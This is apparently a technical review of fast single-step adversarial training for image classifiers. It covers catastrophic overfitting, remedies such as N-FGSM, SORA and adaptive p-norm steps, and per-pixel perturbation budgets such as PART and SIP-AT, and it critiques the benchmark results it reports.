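The two runs with 0.00% robust accuracy suffered catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the perturbations that a single step produces but fails against attacks that take several smaller steps. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 16/255, using FGSM with a random start.

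| Test | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged images | 54.69% | 80.80% |
| FGSM | 34.31% | 76.62% |
| PGD-10 | 26.01% | 0.00% |
| AutoAttack | 12.63% | 0.00% |

The collapse appears only under a multi-step attack. In the training log it looks like sudden progress, because accuracy on the perturbed training images jumps and clean accuracy rises too. Even PGD-10 can understate the collapse. Another single-step method that Zhao and colleagues tested ended with 11.40% accuracy under PGD-10, 3.74% under 50 steps and 0.08% under AutoAttack.

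Training therefore needs a regular check on held-out images, which takes fairly little compute. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on them. Running PGD-10 on 1,000 images takes about 10,000 gradient computations, roughly a tenth of an FGSM epoch over the remaining 49,000. Saving a checkpoint limits the damage from a collapse but can't recover the lost training. When Wong and colleagues stopped their plain FGSM run before its collapse, the network had 38.86% robust accuracy and only 71.14% clean accuracy.

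Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, found another symptom by using FGSM at different radii to attack a collapsed network that had been trained at 8/255. Its accuracy fell sharply at 2/255 but was high again at 6/255, although a larger step should normally do more harm. The loss rose and then fell between the original image and the point where the training step always landed. They call this epsilon overfitting. Checking for it takes little compute, since testing FGSM at a quarter of the training radius requires one gradient computation per image.

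### Random starts and larger noise

A random start makes it harder for the network to adapt to one fixed perturbation, but it also weakens the attack. If a coordinate's perturbation starts uniformly between −ε and ε and increases by ε, its average after clipping to that range is 0.75ε. A step of 1.25ε raises the average to 0.86ε. A step of 2ε takes every coordinate to its limit wherever it started, so clipping removes all the randomness. Training collapsed at this step size in Wong and colleagues' table.

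De Jorge and colleagues introduced N-FGSM in 2022. It uses more noise, which can exceed the radius ε (for example, up to 2ε), and adds a sign step without clipping the result back to the radius. The network therefore trains on some perturbations larger than those it has to withstand. N-FGSM needs no extra gradient computations.

The next table compares several methods on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with training time relative to plain FGSM. Mehouachi and Jabari reproduce these figures from Pan and Yao.

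| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 1.00 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 0.95 |
| Free | 75.20% | 44.34% | 0.99 |
| ZeroGrad | 75.85% | 45.94% | 0.96 |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 0.97 |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 2.81 |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 1.31 |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 1.47 |
| PGD | 85.35% | 44.33% | 3.48 |
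| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 3.52 |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because Pan and Yao tested the best saved checkpoint. The random-start result varied by about five points between runs, compared with 0.4 for N-FGSM, so it is much less dependable.

NuAT and LIET add a term that penalises the network for changing its predictions between nearby versions of an image. Pan and Yao trained the single-step methods with weight averaging, which smooths the parameters over successive updates, so the fair comparison is with PGD that also uses it. That version of PGD is 0.4 points ahead of NuAT but uses 2.4 times the compute. NuAT and LIET lead by more than five points only against PGD without weight averaging. The best single-step method on one dataset can also do poorly on another. On CIFAR-100, NuAT's AutoAttack accuracy was 14.41%, compared with 26.90% for PGD with weight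 averaging and 26.64% for LIET.

### GradAlign and ignoring small gradients

A single step works well when the loss is nearly linear, because the gradient then barely changes across the allowed set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign (2020) trains the network to keep the gradient consistent. It compares the input gradients at two nearby points and adds a penalty that grows with the angle between them. Reducing that penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which slows each update. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, GradAlign took 81% as long as PGD and was only 0.2 points more robust than N-FGSM.

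ZeroGrad, by Golgooni and colleagues (2021), sets the smallest entries of the input gradient to zero because their signs are the most likely to flip during the step. The sign step then leaves those coordinates unchanged. The method adds almost no computation, but a model that avoids collapse may still not be very robust. At 16/255, Zhao and colleagues found that ZeroGrad remained stable in all three runs and ended with an AutoAttack accuracy of 10.87%.

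GradAlign collapsed in all three of their runs at that radius. Mehouachi and Jabari, using a larger network and different training settings, report 26.24% accuracy under PGD for GradAlign at the same radius. How a remedy performs in one setup is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in another.

### SORA: adjusting the step to the curvature

Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, measures how quickly the loss is bending and shortens the step when necessary. Suppose the loss follows a quadratic curve along the sign direction. Its slope then falls at a constant rate. If a step of size α reduces the slope to a fraction r of its starting value, the slope reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at

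$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha}{1-r}, \qquad r = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,g'_i}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

where g is the input gradient before the step and g′ the one after it. In the earlier example of a curved loss, 0.05δ − 0.5δ², the slope is 0.05 at the start and 0.03 after a step of 0.02. That gives r = 0.6 and a best step of 0.02/0.4 = 0.05, which is where the loss peaks.

Training already computes g to make the perturbation. It can get g′ by extending the parameter update's backward pass by one layer, to the input. SORA therefore learns the right step size too late for the current batch and uses it for the next one:

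1. Add random noise of up to ε to the images and compute g.
2. Draw a separate step size for each coordinate, anywhere from 0 to the current α\*, and move the coordinate in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Clip to valid pixel values, but not to the radius.
4. Run the usual update and keep g′ from its backward pass.
5. Update a running average v of the ratio r, with a weight of 5% on the new batch, and set α\* to 0.02/(1 − v), with a maximum of 2ε.

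At a radius of 8/255, the largest step is 16/255 whenever v is above about 0.68. If v falls to 0.5, the largest step drops to about 10/255.

On CIFAR-10, α\* stayed at its maximum for almost all of training, so the adjustment made little difference. It had a large effect on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images with finer texture, where SORA reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 35.54%, compared with 1.90% for N-FGSM and 0.42% for FGSM. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, SORA reached 18.56%, N-FGSM 15.52% and FGSM 0.00%.

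Teymourian and colleagues attribute collapse to fixed perturbations and emphasise varying them as the cure, but their ablation on PathMNIST gives more support to choosing the right step size. Accuracy under PGD-10 was 45.56% with the full method, 45.35% without random step sizes and 17.23% without the curvature rule.

In a comparison of training compute across datasets, SORA used one set of hyperparameters throughout, while a search over settings for the older methods found none that worked on PathMNIST without a large loss elsewhere. Tuning can easily cancel the compute saved by single-step training. If a PGD run takes 3.5 times as much compute as an FGSM run, four FGSM runs use more than one PGD run.

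The same two gradients can be used to detect collapse early. Teymourian and colleagues track the cosine of the angle between g and g′, which they call PertAlign. In one FGSM run, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. That leaves time to shorten the step or switch to PGD.

### Collapse as a learned trigger

Zhao and colleagues explain collapse by analogy with a backdoor, a hidden pattern that an attacker plants in training images so that the model gives a chosen label whenever the pattern appears. In adversarial training, the attack chooses the perturbation to raise the loss for the correct label, so the perturbation can reveal that label. If the network learns to predict the label from the perturbation, it no longer has to recognise the object in an attacked image. This would explain why a collapsed network does well on FGSM images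 but badly on images perturbed in any other way.

To test this, they kept a running average of the sign perturbations for each class and added a loss term that pushes individual perturbations away from their class average. With this term, training at 16/255 no longer collapsed, and final accuracy under PGD-10 was 33.99% instead of 0.00%.

They also found that collapsed networks contained a few weights far from the average size for their layer. Penalizing these outliers kept all three runs stable, with 36.21% accuracy under PGD-10 and 15.70% under AutoAttack. The penalty also helped with a related problem, in which someone adds a faint pattern to each class of training images so that models learn only the pattern. An ordinary network trained on such images classified 10.05% of clean test images correctly, and the penalty raised this to 86.48%. When the pattern was slightly stronger, accuracy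 with the penalty reached only 46.57%.

Other measurements fit the trigger explanation less well. After collapse, the sign perturbations for different classes overlapped completely, although a pattern that reveals the class should make the classes easier to tell apart. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger makes up only a small part of each perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class resembled each other less under FGSM training than under PGD training. Many kinds of regularisation prevent collapse, so the success of two more doesn't show that a trigger caused the collapse. A more direct test would swap perturbations between images of the same class and check whether a collapsed network still benefits from them.

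### The case for concentrated gradients

Mehouachi and Jabari begin with two single-step runs on CIFAR-10, in which L-infinity training at 8/255 collapsed and L2 training at 32/255 remained stable. In the L-infinity run, the participation ratio, which measures how many coordinates carry most of the gradient, fell sharply as the collapse began. They infer that collapse occurs when the gradient is concentrated in a few coordinates and the perturbation is limited by the L-infinity norm. The sign step then points in a very different direction from the gradient, and multi-step attacks can exploit the difference.

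Their remedy is to replace the sign step with the best step under a general p-norm limit, which moves coordinates with small derivatives less than the sign step does. A fixed p didn't work well. At 8/255, training with p = 2 or 4 was stable but gave only 20–40% accuracy under PGD. With p of 32 or more, models were more robust at first and then collapsed. On CIFAR-100, collapse began at p = 16. They therefore choose p for each image based on how concentrated its gradient is.

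They also suggest why noise helps. Random noise added to a gradient raises the participation ratio if it is much larger than many of the small entries, and lowers it on average if it is smaller than every entry. They prove this for noise added to the gradient, but random starts and N-FGSM add noise to the image, which may not produce the same kind of noise in the gradient.

### How the method picks p

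The aim is to turn the step slightly toward the gradient. Let θ be the angle between the gradient and the sign step. The user chooses a fraction β, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, by which to reduce that angle. The method then needs the p that gives the new angle, and solving for it exactly would be slow. For values of the dual exponent q close to 1 (large p), the cosine of the angle is approximately

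$$\cos\theta_p \approx \cos\theta\,\big(1+(q-1)\,\Delta H\big), \qquad \Delta H = \sum_i \rho_i\log\rho_i - \frac1d\sum_i\log\rho_i$$

where ρᵢ is coordinate i's share of the sum of absolute derivatives. ΔH, the entropy gap, is zero when all the derivatives are equally large. Setting the left-hand side to the cosine of the reduced angle gives

$$q = 1+\frac{1}{\Delta H}\left(\frac{\cos((1-\beta)\theta)}{\cos\theta}-1\right), \qquad p=\frac{q}{q-1}$$

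For the four-coordinate gradient used earlier, (0.8, 0.1, −0.05, 0.05), θ is 51.8° and ΔH is 1.42. With β = 0.1, the target angle is 46.7°, which gives q = 1.078 and p of about 14. At a radius of 0.1, the sign step (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) becomes roughly (0.099, 0.084, −0.079, 0.079). Its exact angle to the gradient is 46.7°, so the approximation is accurate here. With β = 0.01, p would be about 125 and the step would almost equal the sign step.

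One training iteration then has five steps:

1. Compute the input gradient at the unchanged image, without a random start.
2. Add a tiny constant to the absolute value of each entry, to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Compute θ, ΔH and p for each image.
4. Perturb the image with the best single step for that p.
5. Update the parameters on the perturbed image.

The extra arithmetic is slight. Training takes 1.02 times as long as with FGSM.

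### Results of the adaptive method

Mehouachi and Jabari trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 at several radii. The table gives the robust accuracy of N-FGSM and their adaptive method against AutoAttack and against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

| Radius | PGD: N-FGSM | PGD: adaptive p | AutoAttack: N-FGSM | AutoAttack: adaptive p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 69.10% | 69.62% | 59.81% | 62.12% |
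| 8/255 | 49.51% | 51.31% | 41.65% | 42.43% |
| 12/255 | 36.82% | 41.09% | 30.17% | 32.13% |
| 16/255 | 25.11% | 37.16% | 22.50% | 25.89% |

At 16/255, the adaptive method leads by 12 points under PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack. Some of that difference may arise because the two sets of results come from different networks, since their clean accuracy also differs. FGSM with a random start has 0.00% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 but 35.77% under AutoAttack, and one network is very unlikely to produce both results. The AutoAttack figures are safer to rely on, and they show a small advantage for the adaptive method at most radii.

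On ImageNet, they fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained network for 15 epochs with β = 0.1 and tested it with PGD. They took the figures for the other three methods from the N-FGSM paper.

| Radius | FGSM | Random start | N-FGSM | Adaptive p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.21% | 36.86% | 38.07% | 37.94% |
| 4/255 | 25.86% | 25.12% | 26.28% | 28.35% |
| 6/255 | 0.08% | 16.49% | 17.12% | 19.79% |

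Plain FGSM collapses at 6/255, where its accuracy is no better than random guessing among 1,000 classes. The adaptive method is 2.7 points ahead of N-FGSM, but this lead is provisional because there are no AutoAttack results.

The cleanest comparison uses Pan and Yao's code and training settings. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adaptive method alone reached 46.77% AutoAttack accuracy, one percentage point below N-FGSM. Mehouachi and Jabari then added a noisy start and a consistency term, which penalises differences between the network's raw scores before and after the step. This raised AutoAttack accuracy to 49.62% and training time to 1.42 times that of FGSM.

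They also ran the same recipe with an ordinary FGSM step, which collapsed on one of three random seeds and reached 49.34% on the other two. Most of the improvement in robustness therefore came from the noise and the consistency term. The adaptive step added about three points of clean accuracy and possibly some stability. Three seeds are too few to be sure about stability, because if both versions collapsed one time in three, the adaptive one would still have a 30% chance of completing three runs without collapsing.

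The adaptive method can also collapse. It stayed stable for 200 epochs in Mehouachi and Jabari's own CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments, but under Pan and Yao's settings it collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04. They recommend a larger β for that dataset.

### Shape or length

The stable L2 run does not show that L2 geometry prevents collapse, because its perturbations are also much shorter. Its radius of 32/255 is about 0.125, while a full L-infinity perturbation at 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, nearly fourteen times as long. Training with short L-infinity perturbations is stable too. Plain FGSM at 4/255 reached an AutoAttack accuracy of 61.58% on the same architecture, with perturbations seven times as long as those in the L2 run.

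Mehouachi and Jabari's L2 runs used radii of 8/255 and 32/255. Even the usual L2 radius of 0.5 is about four times the larger one. To separate the effect of the step's shape from that of its length, someone would have to train with single L2 steps of length 0.5, 1 and 1.74 and see whether robustness collapses. If it doesn't collapse at 1.74, the case for L2 geometry becomes much stronger.

Lowering p has the same problem, because it shrinks the allowed set when the radius stays fixed. A perturbation spread evenly over d coordinates can change each one by at most $\varepsilon d^{-1/p}$. For a CIFAR-10 image and a radius of 8/255, this limit is 6.2/255 at p = 32 (78% of the radius), 4.8/255 at p = 16 and 1.1/255 at p = 4. The low robustness at p = 4 is therefore to be expected, because the training attacks are very weak.

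How much the adaptive method shrinks the step depends on β. The table lists the p that the rule gives and the size of an evenly spread step as a share of the radius, assuming that the derivatives follow a bell curve centred on zero.

| β | p | Step on CIFAR-10 | Step on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 143 | 95% | 92% |
| 0.04 | 37 | 81% | 72% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 60% | 47% |

With β = 0.1 on ImageNet, a radius of 6/255 becomes an effective step of about 2.8/255. Plain FGSM was stable at both 2/255 and 4/255, so the shorter step alone could explain why the adaptive method didn't collapse at 6/255. Training plain FGSM at about 3/255 and testing it at 6/255 would be a simple control.

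Step length explains the CIFAR-10 results less easily. Those runs used β = 0.01, so at 16/255 the typical step would still be about 15/255, well above the 8/255 at which plain FGSM collapsed. But real gradients may be more concentrated than a bell curve, in which case p would be lower and the steps shorter.

Results from other methods also suggest that length is not the whole explanation. The next table shows the calculated average movement in the sign direction and root-mean-square change per coordinate, both in multiples of ε and ignoring the limits on pixel values. The calculation for N-FGSM uses noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, and the one for SORA uses its maximum step.

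| Method | Movement in the sign direction | Root-mean-square change | Outcome on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 1.00 | collapse |
| Random start, step ε, clipped | 0.75 | 0.82 | stable in Wong and colleagues' run |
| Random start, step 2ε, clipped | 1.00 | 1.00 | collapse |
| N-FGSM | 1.00 | 1.53 | stable |
| SORA | 1.00 | 1.29 | stable |

N-FGSM and SORA use longer perturbations than FGSM and take an equally large step in the sign direction, yet they remain stable. Varying the perturbation therefore seems to matter, as does shortening it. The falling participation ratio may still be a useful warning, but it could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. An experiment could test the cause directly by lowering p while enlarging the radius to keep the Euclidean length of the step constant.

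### Single steps under L1 and L0

The number of gradient computations doesn't depend on the norm, so ten L1 steps also require eleven per update. The other work differs a little, since projecting onto an L1 limit usually requires sorting the coordinates. Croce and Hein's E-AT uses L1 attacks for part of its training and takes hardly longer than training for a single norm, so L1 attacks can't be much slower.

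*Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) points out that free and fast training both assumed an L-infinity limit, so they provide little evidence about single-step L1 training. Mehouachi and Jabari's formula covers p ≥ 2, and they leave values between 1 and 2 for future work.

There are also reasons to expect a single L1 step to work less well. At the usual radius of 12, the best step uses the whole budget on a few dozen coordinates at most and moves many of them to black or white. The gradient describes the loss only for small changes, so it is a poor guide to a change 10 or 30 times as large as 8/255. It also does not capture how the chosen coordinates interact. With several steps, the attack can recompute the gradient and choose other coordinates.

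L0 is harder still, because the attack can set each coordinate it picks to any valid value. A single gradient can rank the coordinates, but the ranking may be wrong after the first few change. An L0 attack that recomputes the gradient after each of k changes needs k + 1 gradient computations per update, the same as k-step PGD. For both norms, it is sensible to start with multi-step training and to test any single-step version against a multi-step attack under the same norm.

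## Giving each pixel its own budget

Every L-infinity attack so far has given each coordinate the same limit. A budget map replaces that single number with a list, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_d$, and allows the attacker to change coordinate i by at most $\varepsilon_i$:

$$S=\{\delta:\ |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{for every } i\}$$

In two dimensions, this set is a rectangle instead of a square. A coordinate with a limit of zero cannot change, and setting all the limits equal gives the ordinary L-infinity constraint.

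### How unequal limits change the attack

PGD needs little adjustment, because each limit still applies to only one coordinate. The projection clips every coordinate to its own range and then to valid pixel values. The best single step moves coordinate $i$ by $\varepsilon_i$ in the direction of the sign of its derivative $g_i$, so the linearised loss rises by $\sum_i \varepsilon_i|g_i|$. As with a radius schedule, step sizes should scale with the limits, for example a quarter of each coordinate's limit. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (2021) uses a more general weighted norm that can also link the limits of correlated coordinates.

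The table uses the earlier four-coordinate gradient, (0.8, 0.1, −0.05, 0.05). Its last column gives the rise in loss when each coordinate's limit is the map's average.

| Limits | Average limit | Rise in loss | Rise with equal limits of the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| (0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.0625 | 0.090 | 0.0625 |
| (0.05, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.0875 | 0.060 | 0.0875 |
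| (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.075 |
| (0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.144 | 0.100 |

Halving the limit on the three weak coordinates cuts the average limit by 37.5% but the rise in loss by only 10%. Halving it on the strong coordinate alone cuts the average by 12.5% and the rise by 40%. The general rule is

$$\sum_i\varepsilon_i|g_i| = d\,\big(\bar\varepsilon\,\overline{|g|}+\mathrm{cov}(\varepsilon,|g|)\big)$$

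where the bars are averages over the coordinates and cov is the covariance. For a given average limit, a budget map makes the single-step attack stronger than equal limits do if the larger limits fall on the larger derivatives, and weaker if they fall on the smaller ones.

A stronger training attack doesn't always produce a better network, as the earlier example of training at too large a radius showed. A map that only lowers limits also shrinks the set of perturbations the network learns to withstand, so if the test still allows 8/255 at every pixel, the attacker can use perturbations that never appeared in training. A network that withstands every perturbation within a map is guaranteed to withstand attacks with the same limit at every pixel only if that limit is no larger than the map's smallest entry.

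### The four-region pilot

Zhang and colleagues began with an experiment that didn't require measuring pixel importance. They divided CIFAR-10 images into four equal regions and limited perturbations to 6/255 in one region and 12/255 in the other three. They trained ResNet-18, a small residual network, twice, with the lower limit in a different region each time. The average limit was 10.5/255 in both runs. They measured robust accuracy with 20-step PGD.

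| Region with the limit of 6/255 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom right | 76.77% | 46.75% |
| Upper left | 78.00% | 47.69% |

Moving the low limit raised both figures, by 1.23 and 0.94 points. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much results varied between these runs. In their later CIFAR-10 experiments, the standard deviation was at most about 0.3 points for either measure, so these increases are probably larger than the usual variation between runs.

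The pilot compares two unequal maps but has no run at 10.5/255 everywhere. We therefore can't tell whether the upper-left map is better than equal limits or the bottom-right map is worse. The result supports the claim that location matters, but it doesn't establish that unequal limits help.

### How PART chooses the limits

Zhang and colleagues then built a method, pixel-reweighted adversarial training (PART), that sets the limits separately for each image:

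1. Train with equal limits for 20 epochs, because a network's early judgements about which regions matter are unreliable.
2. For each image, compute a class activation map, which estimates how much each region contributes to the score for a class.
3. Enlarge the map to the size of the image and rescale it so that the regions it highlights have weights above 1.
4. Keep the limit at 8/255 where the weight is above 1, and lower it to 7/255 elsewhere.
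5. Run PGD with these limits and update the network on the perturbed image.

They mainly use a version of the map called GradCAM. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier produces many small grids of activations, each responding to a different visual pattern. If $A_k$ is grid k and Y is the score for the class, GradCAM computes

$$a_k=\frac1Z\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial Y}{\partial A_{k,uv}},\qquad M=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k a_kA_k\Big)$$

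where u and v run over the cells of the grid and Z is a normalising constant. Suppose there are two grids, with $a_1=2$ and $a_2=-1$. A cell with activations of 3 and 1 gets a value of 5. A cell with activations of 1 and 4 would get −2, which the formula replaces with 0.

These maps are coarse. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the last grid is 4 × 4, so each cell covers a block of about 8 × 8 pixels. They also measure something different from the input gradient. A region can contribute a lot to the class score without containing the coordinates that would raise the loss fastest, so PART may not give those coordinates its larger limits.

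The default map is also close to uniform, with an average limit between 7/255 and 8/255. Applying the same 7:8 ratio to the four-coordinate gradient gives limits of (0.1, 0.0875, 0.0875, 0.0875) and raises the loss by 0.0975, only 2.5% less than equal limits do. Zhang and colleagues chose 7/255 without a search, to avoid extra training runs.

Their formula lowers the limit by multiplying the perturbation by a mask after every step, with an entry of 1 in important regions and 7/8 elsewhere. Projection would not alter a change of 4/255, which is already within the 7/255 limit, but the mask shrinks it to 3.5/255. The difference is harmless at the default setting, because steps of 2/255 still bring a coordinate from zero to 7/255 by the sixth step if its gradient keeps the same sign. With a mask entry of 1/2, meant to give a limit of 4/255, each step adds 2/255 and then halves the total, so the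 change never exceeds 2/255. If the code follows the formula, the runs with the lowest limits trained against a weaker attack than intended.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the mask in two contradictory ways. In the main text, pixels with a weight above 1 keep the full limit, but the pseudocode in the appendix lowers the limit for those pixels, so the important pixels get the smaller limit. The stated motivation fits the main text, so the pseudocode is probably a mistake, but anyone reproducing the results should check the released code.

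### PART's results

Zhang and colleagues compared PART with training that gives every pixel the same limit of 8/255. They used three datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and TinyImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes). They trained a wide residual network on TinyImageNet and ResNet-18 on the other two, and combined PART with standard adversarial training, TRADES and MART (a variant that treats misclassified images separately in the loss). The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs. Robust accuracy is measured with AutoAttack, using a limit of 8/255 on every pixel.

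| Dataset | Base method | Clean: equal limits | Clean: PART | AutoAttack: equal limits | AutoAttack: PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 82.58 ± 0.14% | 83.42 ± 0.26% | 41.63 ± 0.22% | 41.74 ± 0.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 78.16 ± 0.15% | 79.36 ± 0.31% | 45.05 ± 0.12% | 45.97 ± 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 76.82 ± 0.28% | 78.67 ± 0.10% | 45.10 ± 0.06% | 45.19 ± 0.04% |
| SVHN | Standard | 91.06 ± 0.24% | 93.14 ± 0.05% | 45.48 ± 0.05% | 45.67 ± 0.13% |
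| SVHN | TRADES | 88.91 ± 0.28% | 91.35 ± 0.11% | 52.21 ± 0.47% | 53.07 ± 0.67% |
| SVHN | MART | 89.76 ± 0.08% | 91.42 ± 0.36% | 49.10 ± 0.23% | 49.92 ± 0.10% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard | 43.51 ± 0.13% | 44.87% | 10.53 ± 0.14% | 10.76 ± 0.06% |
| TinyImageNet | TRADES | 43.05 ± 0.15% | 44.31 ± 0.12% | 12.55 ± 0.09% | 12.84 ± 0.14% |
| TinyImageNet | MART | 42.68 ± 0.22% | 43.75 ± 0.24% | 13.42 ± 0.16% | 13.68 ± 0.13% |

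Clean accuracy rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.4 points, well beyond the variation between runs. Robust accuracy changed much less. With standard training on CIFAR-10 it rose by 0.11 points, half the standard deviation of the baseline. The 0.92-point gain with TRADES on the same dataset is less likely to be due to chance. The safest conclusion is that PART raised clean accuracy without measurably reducing robustness.

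A slightly smaller uniform radius would also be expected to raise clean accuracy, so the question is whether the map adds anything. Three of Zhang and colleagues' further experiments bear on this:

- **Out-of-date maps.** Recomputing the maps only every ten epochs increased the gain in clean accuracy. With MART on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy reached 80.00%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell to 44.61%, half a point below equal limits. An old map lowers the limits on some pixels that have since become important, so this may be the effect of a weaker attack.
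- **Other kinds of map.** Two alternatives to GradCAM gave almost the same results, with clean accuracy between 83.34% and 83.42% and AutoAttack accuracy between 41.74% and 42.03%. Either the three maps highlight much the same regions or the exact map hardly matters. A random map would help to separate these explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not try one.
- **Lower limits.** Reducing the lower limit from 7/255 towards 4/255 gave more clean accuracy and slightly less robustness. When the upper limit was 12/255, lower limits of 11/255 or 10/255 improved clean accuracy without affecting robustness. The test radius was still 8/255, so these networks had protection to spare, and a smaller uniform radius might have done the same.

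A theoretical argument in the paper adds little. It considers a linear model of two pixels, $f(x)=\omega_1x_1+\omega_2x_2+b$, with a squared loss. In the case that the main theorem treats, one pixel moves to its limit and the other moves by

$$\delta_2=\frac{y-f(x)-\omega_1\varepsilon_1}{\omega_2}$$

Substituting this into the model gives an output of y and a loss of zero. The conditions used to derive the theorem hold at every point where the loss is level, including minima such as this one. The attacker wants the maximum, which for this model lies at a corner, where both pixels are at their limits. Zhang and colleagues also state that their analysis does not cover how pixel importance affects training.

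### Attacks adapted to PART, and the cost

Zhang and colleagues tested PART against an attacker who knows how it works by using the same kind of map in the attack, with limits of 12/255 in important regions and 8/255 elsewhere. The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against two 100-step attacks, PGD and the minimum-margin attack (MMA), which they describe as faster than AutoAttack and about as strong.

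| Base method | PGD: equal limits | PGD: PART | MMA: equal limits | MMA: PART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.72 ± 0.04% | 36.84 ± 0.07% | 34.85 ± 0.07% | 35.17 ± 0.05% |
| TRADES | 43.08 ± 0.06% | 43.61 ± 0.03% | 39.82 ± 0.03% | 40.48 ± 0.02% |
| MART | 43.96 ± 0.08% | 44.35 ± 0.09% | 38.74 ± 0.08% | 40.20 ± 0.07% |

PART does better in every comparison, by 0.1 to 1.5 points. This test uses larger perturbations in the regions where PART kept its full limit. PART's more obvious weakness is in the other regions, where it trained at 7/255, but the ordinary AutoAttack test already covers that by allowing 8/255 everywhere.

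PART also showed none of the five symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. For example, its accuracy fell from 76.31% after one PGD step to 43.65% after 20, and to zero when the attacker could change the image without limit. PART was more accurate than standard training on all 19 types of mild corruption, which included noise, blur and weather effects. With Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 82.46% compared with 81.05%, a gain close to the one on clean images.

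Computing a new map for every image makes training much slower. On two A100 GPUs, standard training took 1 hour 15 minutes and PART took 2 hours 11 minutes, or 76% longer. The increase was 60% with TRADES and 83% with MART, while memory use grew by about 7%. Updating the maps every ten epochs avoids most of this computation, but it also reduced robustness somewhat in the CIFAR-10 runs.

### Leaving the important pixels unperturbed

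Redgrave and Czajka (2025) took the opposite approach in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. Their method, SIP-AT, sets the limit to zero on the pixels that matter most for the label and keeps it at 8/255 on the rest.

As described earlier, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by teaching the network to ignore useful but fragile features. The reasoning is that if the attack never changes the important parts of the image, the network can keep using the fragile features there.

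A person can mark the important pixels, or a trained network can select them. To select them automatically, Redgrave and Czajka computed the gradient of a trained network's output with respect to the input, then froze the smallest set of coordinates that accounted for at least half of the total absolute gradient. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they took the gradients from a wide residual network already trained with standard adversarial training, because earlier work had found the gradients of robust networks easier to interpret.

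In the four-coordinate example, the strong coordinate has 80% of the total absolute gradient, so the rule freezes only that one. The average limit falls by 25% and the rise in loss by 80%. On the network that produced the map, freezing the coordinates that hold at least half of the total absolute gradient always removes at least half of the attack's linearised effect on the output. If the derivatives followed a bell curve, the rule would freeze about 24% of the coordinates. The average limit would drop from 8/255 to about 6.1/255, but a single step would be only as strong as a uniform attack at 4/255.

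The effect on another network may be smaller, because its largest derivatives may be at other coordinates. The average limit also depends on how the network that produced the map was trained. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) finds that training with a larger L-infinity radius makes such gradient maps sparser, so the same rule should freeze fewer coordinates when the map comes from a network trained this way.

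Redgrave and Czajka tested with AutoAttack at four radii and allowed it to change every pixel, including those they had not perturbed during training. Their CIFAR-10 results are below, with the spread over five runs.

| Network and training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 74.39 ± 0.15% | 68.33 ± 0.12% | 62.14 ± 0.10% | 49.59 ± 0.17% | 28.40 ± 0.22% |
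| ResNet-18, PART | 79.99 ± 0.08% | 75.34 ± 0.13% | 70.33 ± 0.12% | 58.80 ± 0.10% | 34.89 ± 0.14% |
| ResNet-18, SIP-AT | 82.34 ± 0.06% | 77.69 ± 0.12% | 72.40 ± 0.14% | 60.15 ± 0.18% | 35.10 ± 0.29% |
| Wide network, standard | 83.85 ± 0.13% | 80.07 ± 0.10% | 75.96 ± 0.18% | 66.31 ± 0.31% | 45.52 ± 0.62% |
| Wide network, PART | 78.48 ± 0.13% | 73.88 ± 0.06% | 68.73 ± 0.13% | 57.21 ± 0.31% | 33.84 ± 0.35% |
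| Wide network, SIP-AT | 86.07 ± 0.12% | 81.26 ± 0.13% | 75.73 ± 0.29% | 63.04 ± 0.30% | 36.50 ± 0.37% |

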